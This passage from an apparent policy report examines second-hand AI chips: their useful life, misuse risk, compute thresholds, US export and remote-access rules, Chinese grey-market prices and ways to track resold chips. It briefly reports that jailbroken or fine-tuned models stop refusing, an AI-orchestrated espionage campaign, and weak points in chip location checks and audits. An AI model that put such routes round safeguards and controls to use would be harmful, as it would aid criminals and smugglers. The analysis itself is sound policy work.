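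Thompson's claim is too strong, because some chips do useful work long after most companies would have fully depreciated them. Google still uses eight-year-old TPUs, and CoreWeave has a contract for A100s that runs into 2029. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) also reports an Alpine Macro estimate that software updates can make A100s two to three times as fast as they were at first.

But the critics are right that the benefit would not last for decades. The V100 lost 99.4% of its price in under eight years, and current software is already dropping support for it. If a crash came in 2027, H100s bought in 2024 might have another four or five useful years, whereas a fibre cable laid in 2001 could still be carrying traffic today.

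Bowley also objects that cheap hardware is not necessarily open. The internet ran on shared standards, while a few companies control AI chips and their software. This is a serious problem for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which outsiders can hardly use without the companies' help. It is less serious for Nvidia's GPUs, which anyone can buy and which run PyTorch, open-weight models and scientific simulations, though they depend on Nvidia's drivers.

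Thompson expects power stations and chip factories to be the lasting benefit of the boom. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that the company had been short of space and power rather than chips, and that space and power assets last 15 to 20 years. If a crash left data centres with power half empty, they would offer a cheap place to run old chips, which most buyers of used accelerators lack. Companies would probably buy those data centres, so everyone else would benefit mainly through low rents.

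A crash could also leave people with less to spend. Doctorow himself expects it to damage the economy so badly that most people won't be able to buy advanced GPUs. Universities might see bargains on eBay just as their grants shrank. Developers might run short of money and stop releasing open-weight models, though models already downloaded would still work.

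## Misuse, and controls on used chips

Whatever helps a university run its own AI model could also help a fraudster. The argument that retired accelerators would lead to more misuse has five premises:

1. Some harmful projects need a capable AI model.
2. Companies that host models watch for abuse and can refuse to help.
3. People who run a model themselves escape that check.
4. The cost of hardware now holds some of them back.
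5. Cheap used chips would remove that barrier.

### Whom the cost of hardware holds back

Many crimes need no AI, and others need only a weak model. A capable model matters when the work takes skill, such as finding flaws in software, or when one person wants to do the work of hundreds.

Hosted services do catch people who misuse them, though sometimes late. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes was Chinese state-sponsored used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. A few attacks succeeded before Anthropic banned the accounts. The attackers could have run an open-weight model unmonitored, but they chose a hosted one, presumably because it was better.

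Some models refuse malicious requests much less often than others. For its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, tested models using a common trick for getting round refusals. DeepSeek's open-weight R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Running a model privately removes the host's check. An owner can fine-tune a model until it stops refusing, and the developer can't withdraw a copy already downloaded. Renting GPUs leaves a partial check, because the provider knows who pays the bill, though it seldom reads what a customer's model writes. Buying a used card for cash leaves no record of who paid, which may be the main advantage of a used chip over a rented one for a wrongdoer.

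The fourth premise is the weakest, because small-scale misuse already costs very little:

- Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 downloadable add-ons for making fake pictures of real people, nearly all of them women. Making an add-on took about 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.
- The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, confirmed 1,286 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2025, against two a year earlier. Its analysts think that offenders adapted freely available models to make some of them.
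- Researchers at New York University built a prototype of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files for money, in which a language model does the planning. They estimated that one complete attack would use about $0.70 worth of tokens from a commercial service. The prototype could also run on an open-weight model small enough for a gaming card.

Some people use other people's computers instead of paying for hardware. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 computers in 130 countries whose owners had left an open-weight model exposed to strangers on the internet.

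Even the largest open-weight models are affordable to run on rented chips for a short project. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits on 24 H100s, which would cost about $15,800 to rent for a week at the median posted price in November 2026. So cheap used chips would make the most difference to someone who wants to run such a model privately for months. That person would still need power, cooling and the skill to keep dozens of old chips working.

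### Harms that more computing would increase

More computing helps a wrongdoer only if a lack of computing is holding the project back. That might be true if the plan requires running a great many copies of a model at once or training a specialised model that nobody has released. Other projects lack knowledge, materials or a person willing to carry them out.

Access to computing is probably not what limits mass fraud. In *DumpsterCluster*, 128 V100s running an 8B model on chatbot conversations produced 21,500 tokens per second, or 1.9 billion a day. Together AI would charge about $186 for that many. At full power the V100s would use $55 to $166 of electricity a day, depending on its price, so they would save a fraudster little. They could run a model that doesn't refuse requests, but so could a gaming card. A fraudster also has to reach victims, win their trust and move the money.

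The search for software flaws is a stronger case for concern, because a thousand copies of a model can examine a thousand programs. Defenders can use cheap chips for this too. They can also inspect their own code before releasing it, and use the best hosted models. Large developers tend to reach new capabilities first, as Pilz, Heim and Brown argue, which gives defenders some time. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install a repair, which small organisations often do late.

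Specialised models can need far less computing than general ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousandth of its general threshold. At 40% utilisation, the 9,600 A100s listed on eBay could do that much computing in a day, and the DumpsterCluster could do it in six months. A small group could therefore use second-hand chips to train a narrow but worrying model. To cause harm with it, the group would still need suitable data, a laboratory, materials and practical skill.

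### Why governments regulate chips, and how resale interferes

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) explain why computing power is easier to govern than data or software, which anyone can copy. Large amounts are hard to hide, suppliers can withhold it from particular customers, officials can count it, and only a few companies make advanced chips. Resale weakens all four advantages, though not equally.

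Electricity use reveals a big cluster. The eBay machine would draw about 6.5 megawatts on one site, including cooling. If a dealer sold its 300 racks separately, each would draw about 22 kilowatts, which an electricity company would hardly notice. Scattered racks are much less useful for training a large model, but they can still run one.

Withholding chips becomes harder once the original buyer can resell them. Nvidia can refuse to sell to a customer, and a cloud company can close an account, but neither controls a chip that someone else owns.

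Resale gradually makes it harder to count computing capacity. An A100 has the same capacity whoever owns it, so officials can still work out the total for any cluster they know about. But after two or three resales, Nvidia's sales records become a poor guide to who has the chips.

Of the features that help regulators control new chips, concentrated supply carries over best to used ones. Any past buyer could sell its chips, but five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, and lenders restrict the sale of many other chips. As long as most large owners keep their chips, regulators can track most of the supply by monitoring a few dozen companies. A wave of bankruptcies would make that harder.

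### Thresholds for training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model usually takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

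The United States has dropped two federal thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP. One was in Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The other was in the AI Diffusion Rule, published a week earlier by the outgoing administration, which would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models above the threshold (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). The government never enforced that rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

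California still uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in a law that took effect in January 2026. The law places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

The next table shows what someone could do with the 9,600 A100s from eBay before reaching these thresholds, assuming 40% utilisation.

| Activity | Training FLOP | Time | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (California)? |
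|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an 8B model on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4 seconds | No | No |
| Train a specialised model | 10²³ | 1 day | No | No |
| Train a large model for nine months | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 9 months | Yes | No |
| Run a downloaded model for years | None | – | No | No |

Fine-tuning and private use are the most likely kinds of misuse, and both stay far below the thresholds. The EU's duties also apply only to developers who put a model on the European market. A criminal group that trained a model for its own use would be very unlikely to notify the Commission.

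The thresholds apply to models, so the sale of a cluster does not trigger them. Biden's order tried to cover hardware too, by telling companies to report acquiring any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, along with its location. The eBay machine's peak is about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so its buyer would not have had to report it. A limit low enough to include it would also include any company with about 1,330 new B200s.

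### American export rules and used chips

American export rules classify a chip by its performance and make no general exception for age. Their main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = (trillions of operations per second) × (bits in each number).

An A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 312 × 16, or 4,992. That is just above 4,800, the main export-control cut-off for advanced chips since 2023. A V100 has a TPP of only 2,000 and is too large for its speed to meet the separate test for compact chips, so it falls outside this category. The chips that are cheapest to buy are therefore the easiest to export, although other rules on banned buyers and uses still apply.

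Whether a sale needs an export licence depends on where the chip is going and who will control it. An owner in Texas can sell A100s to a university in Ohio without one because the chips stay in the country. Sales to China need a licence, as do sales to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever those companies are. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge of export controls, confirmed the second requirement, which dates from November 2023, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

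Since 19 November 2026, most sales of advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand have also needed a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement excludes companies with American headquarters. A seller would normally need a licence to supply used A100s to a Brazilian university, even though the chips are six years old.

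The controls still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. If a Malaysian company buys an A100, reselling it to another Malaysian company is an "in-country transfer", and sending it to a third country is a "reexport".

China is a partial exception, because eligibility depends on the export route as well as the chip. In January 2026 the agency began to consider direct exports from the United States case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, according to the Compute Law Blog. A100s and H100s meet both limits. Reexports to China from other countries remain largely barred, so the same used H100 could be eligible if shipped from Texas but not from Thailand.

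Few resellers could use this route, however. The conditions in the Federal Register include a promise that production for China will not take factory capacity from American customers. Shipments of a product to China must also stay below half of its shipments to American users. A dealer in used A100s has no factory to which the first condition could apply, and no sensible way to calculate the shipment ratio for the second.

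### Remote access and the November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could often rent them in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing over a network was not an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Its new rule on remote access is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

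A seller needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Computing counts as significant if the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP) is more than 12 million.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
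|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |

The eBay machine has a total TPP of about 48 million. A foreign buyer who rented a quarter of it to Chinese companies would stay just below the limit. Data centres that share work over a network are counted together, so splitting a cluster between two linked buildings doesn't lower the total. A small operator with a thousand used A100s would stay below the limit on its own.

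The rule clearly covers secondhand owners. Morrison Foerster notes that it applies to a later change of use, even if whoever now has the chips took no part in the original sale. A German company that bought used H100s to serve European customers could therefore need a licence before renting a thousand of them to a Chinese customer. Data centres that were already providing this much computing have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

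"Knowledge" is a likely weak point, because the seller of a few hundred chips may have little idea what the buyer will do with them, and the buyer can change customers years later. The agency is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the details could change.

### What buyers pay in China

China's grey market shows how much old chips can be worth where buyers can't easily get new ones. A100 server prices there tripled in June 2026, to as much as $82,000, after a customs freeze and the crackdown on smuggling, James reported. Buyers were also adapting gaming GPUs for AI. If the servers held the usual eight A100s, the top price was $10,250 per GPU, including its share of the server. Loose 40 GB modules had sold for $1,900 on eBay in March.

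Newer chips cost far more. According to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026), servers with Nvidia's B300 were on offer there in November 2026 for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. A B300 does about as much 16-bit arithmetic as a B200. With eight GPUs per server, the top prices work out to about $190 per TFLOP/s for the B300s and $33 for the A100s, so Chinese buyers have good reason to bid for old hardware.

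These prices suggest that controls make chips scarce without keeping them out. Competition between traders would soon remove the price difference if enforcement had no effect, and there would be no chips to sell if it were completely effective. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced chips reaching China through university purchases and Southeast Asian intermediaries. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

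High prices in China also affect buyers of used chips elsewhere. A dealer who could get $10,250 for an A100 has little reason to sell it to a university for $1,900, unless the risk of prosecution outweighs the difference. Enforcement may therefore keep used chips cheaper elsewhere, even as it raises their price in China.

### Four ways to control used chips

| Measure | Main cost | Effect on legitimate buyers | Chips already sold |
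|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Keeping records current | Paperwork and less privacy | Only if owners register them |
| Location checks | Software, servers and inspections | Chips must stay online and supported | Newer designs first |
| Buyer checks | Staff time for each sale | Delays, worst for small buyers | Yes, at the next honest sale |
| Buy-back or destruction | The chips' market value | Fewer and dearer used chips | Yes, if owners take part |

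A registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location. If recording a sale cost $20, covering the 337,500 used chips in the earlier supply example would cost $6.75 million a year, about 1% of the price of that many 40 GB A100s. Some of the data already exist, since CoreWeave's lenders receive the serial numbers of the racks they finance. But smugglers won't report their sales, so a registry works best alongside some way to check where the chips are.

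*Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends making a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. This would close a gap in tracking, because the first buyer has little reason to monitor a chip after selling it.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The most promising location checks use the time a message takes to travel. A trusted server sends a challenge to the chip, which signs its answer with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

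distance ≤ 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds) / 2.

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometres away and can't be in Shenzhen. A slow response reveals little about distance, because a busy network can also cause delays. CSET estimates that the best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to detect most smuggling between countries, but not a sale within the same city.

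Someone who has the chip might also extract its secret key and use it to answer location checks from the approved site while the chip runs elsewhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by small differences in its hardware rather than by a key. Their prototype recognised up to 100% of GPUs, though only in small tests.

Estimates of the cost of location verification differ because they cover different systems. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET prefers a central system backed by physical inspections, and calls its cost "feasible but non-trivial". It thinks the checks would produce useful leads, but that people have paid too little attention to their shortcomings.

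The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check. In a March 2026 letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia, a member of the association, didn't respond to a request to confirm this.

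As of 8 December 2026 the act was not yet law, but the House of Representatives had included it in its annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

The June version, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on covered chips that companies export, reexport or transfer abroad. The mechanism could be a location check, regular audits or statements from a reliable company that it still has all its chips. Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. The text does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips or "kill switches", and it exempts chips inside the United States.

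The requirement applies when a chip moves, so it could cover an old A100 that an American owner sells abroad in 2028, if the final definition of a covered chip includes the A100. It would not cover an A100 that stays where it is, or one that smugglers have already taken to China.

Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so those being inspected could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive. Rehman was criticising an earlier version, but the June text also describes the audits as periodic.

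Nvidia has begun to act against smuggling before any law requires it to. On 30 November it said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Voltgrid News reports that the software covers 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia gave no date for the requirement. JPMorgan's estimate of AI chip shipments in 2026 alone is 163 times that number.

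Location checks are harder to add to older chips. An Nvidia official told Reuters in December 2025 that location software would come first to Blackwell chips, whose security features are better suited to it, while the company looked at options for the older Hopper and Ampere chips. The checks could also stop working on secondhand chips when Nvidia ends software support.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that some foreign customers distrust any tracking and that Nvidia fears losing sales as a result. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the act, replies that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and could not reveal what the chip was computing. The ownership records that the June text permits would be more intrusive.

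### Buyer checks, buy-backs and destruction

Checks on buyers are the easiest measure to apply to old chips, because they work without any special features in the hardware. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between verifying where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. A dealer can check a buyer's identity and owners, and ask whether the buyer has enough power to run the chips. Marketplaces such as Stoa and Nodestream already vet some of the people who trade on them.

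A $300 check on the buyer would be trivial for the $59.7 million eBay machine, but would cost five times as much as a used V100. A sensible rule would exempt small sales, though a determined buyer could then make many small purchases. Dealers also couldn't clear a buyer just for being a university, since universities appear among the smuggling routes C4ADS describes. But if dealers refused every foreign university they didn't know, the checks would hurt the buyers who might benefit most from used chips.

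Buying back or destroying chips would be the most thorough measure and the most expensive. At March 2026 prices, 337,500 used chips would cost about $640 million if they were all 40 GB A100s and $6.2 billion if they were all H100s. A large buy-back would also raise prices. Owners in China would have no reason to take part, because an A100 has sold there for several times the eBay price.

A government could instead require owners to destroy retired chips, with an inspector to match serial numbers and certify the destruction. This would cost the government less, but owners would lose the resale value and might keep old chips running longer to avoid that loss. Universities and small companies would lose their supply of cheap accelerators, while anyone planning small-scale misuse could still buy a gaming card.
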